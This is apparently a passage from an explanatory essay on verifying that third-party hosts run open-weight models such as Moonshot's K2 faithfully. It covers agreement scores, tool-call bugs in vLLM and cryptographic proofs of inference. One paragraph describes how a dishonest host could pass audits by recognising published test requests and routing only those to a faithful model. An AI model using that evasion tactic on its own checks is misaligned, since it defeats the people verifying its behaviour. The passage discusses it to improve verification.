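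Even a perfect host wouldn't score 100% for agreement with Moonshot's API, because the model's output is partly random. When Moonshot compared its API with itself, the September 2025 version of K2 averaged 84%, so Moonshot set the passing mark at 80%. In November 2025, Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%. Nebius's copy called tools 644 times, about half as often as the official one. Together passed on agreement, but only 72% of its tool calls were in the right format.

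If a shop used such a host, its refund agent might promise a refund without looking up the order, or request one in a format the harness couldn't read. The shop would probably blame the model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* warns that trust in open models will collapse if users can't tell a weak model from one that is run badly.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one of these failures to its causes. vLLM is an open-source program that many hosts could use to run a model. In an early test, it produced only 218 valid tool calls from K2, against 1,286 on Moonshot's API. An engineer found three faults:

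- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just continued the text.
- It converted empty messages into a list, and the list's code ended up in the prompt.
- It discarded valid tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected format.

After Moonshot and the engineer made repairs, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't included in the request. Moonshot's own API prevents these errors with an extra component that restricts what the model can write, and it also corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them. Hosts that download the weights don't get either feature. Even the developer's "bare" model may therefore depend on software that its customers don't know about.

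Moonshot has since widened its checks to images, long answers and coding. It plans to rank hosts publicly, and it gives them early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do. This is one of the few arrangements in which a developer routinely learns how other companies run its model.

A dishonest host could still pass, because Moonshot has published half of its test requests and the host could recognise them and send only those to a faithful copy of the model. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that keeping the questions secret only delays this, because a host sees each question when it arrives. They also distinguish a host that is always slightly off from one that is usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. In their tests of seven services running DeepSeek models, large occasional errors, which an average score could miss, went together with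 falling success on long agent tasks.

Cryptography might eventually provide stronger evidence. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes that a host attach to each answer a proof that a customer could check on an ordinary computer. The proof is meant to expose hidden changes, such as a cheaper model or a shortened context, without revealing the model's weights or private prompts. It would cover only the model's computation, not what the shop's software did with the answer.

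Moonshot can easily test a host because the host accepts the same requests as Moonshot's own API, but a finished product usually accepts only what its customers can type or say. A developer could pose as a customer of the shop and complain about a broken kettle, much as PIRG bought a teddy bear and talked to it. The developer would see the agent's replies, but would need a real order to test the refunds and could learn about the $50 rule only by trying different amounts.
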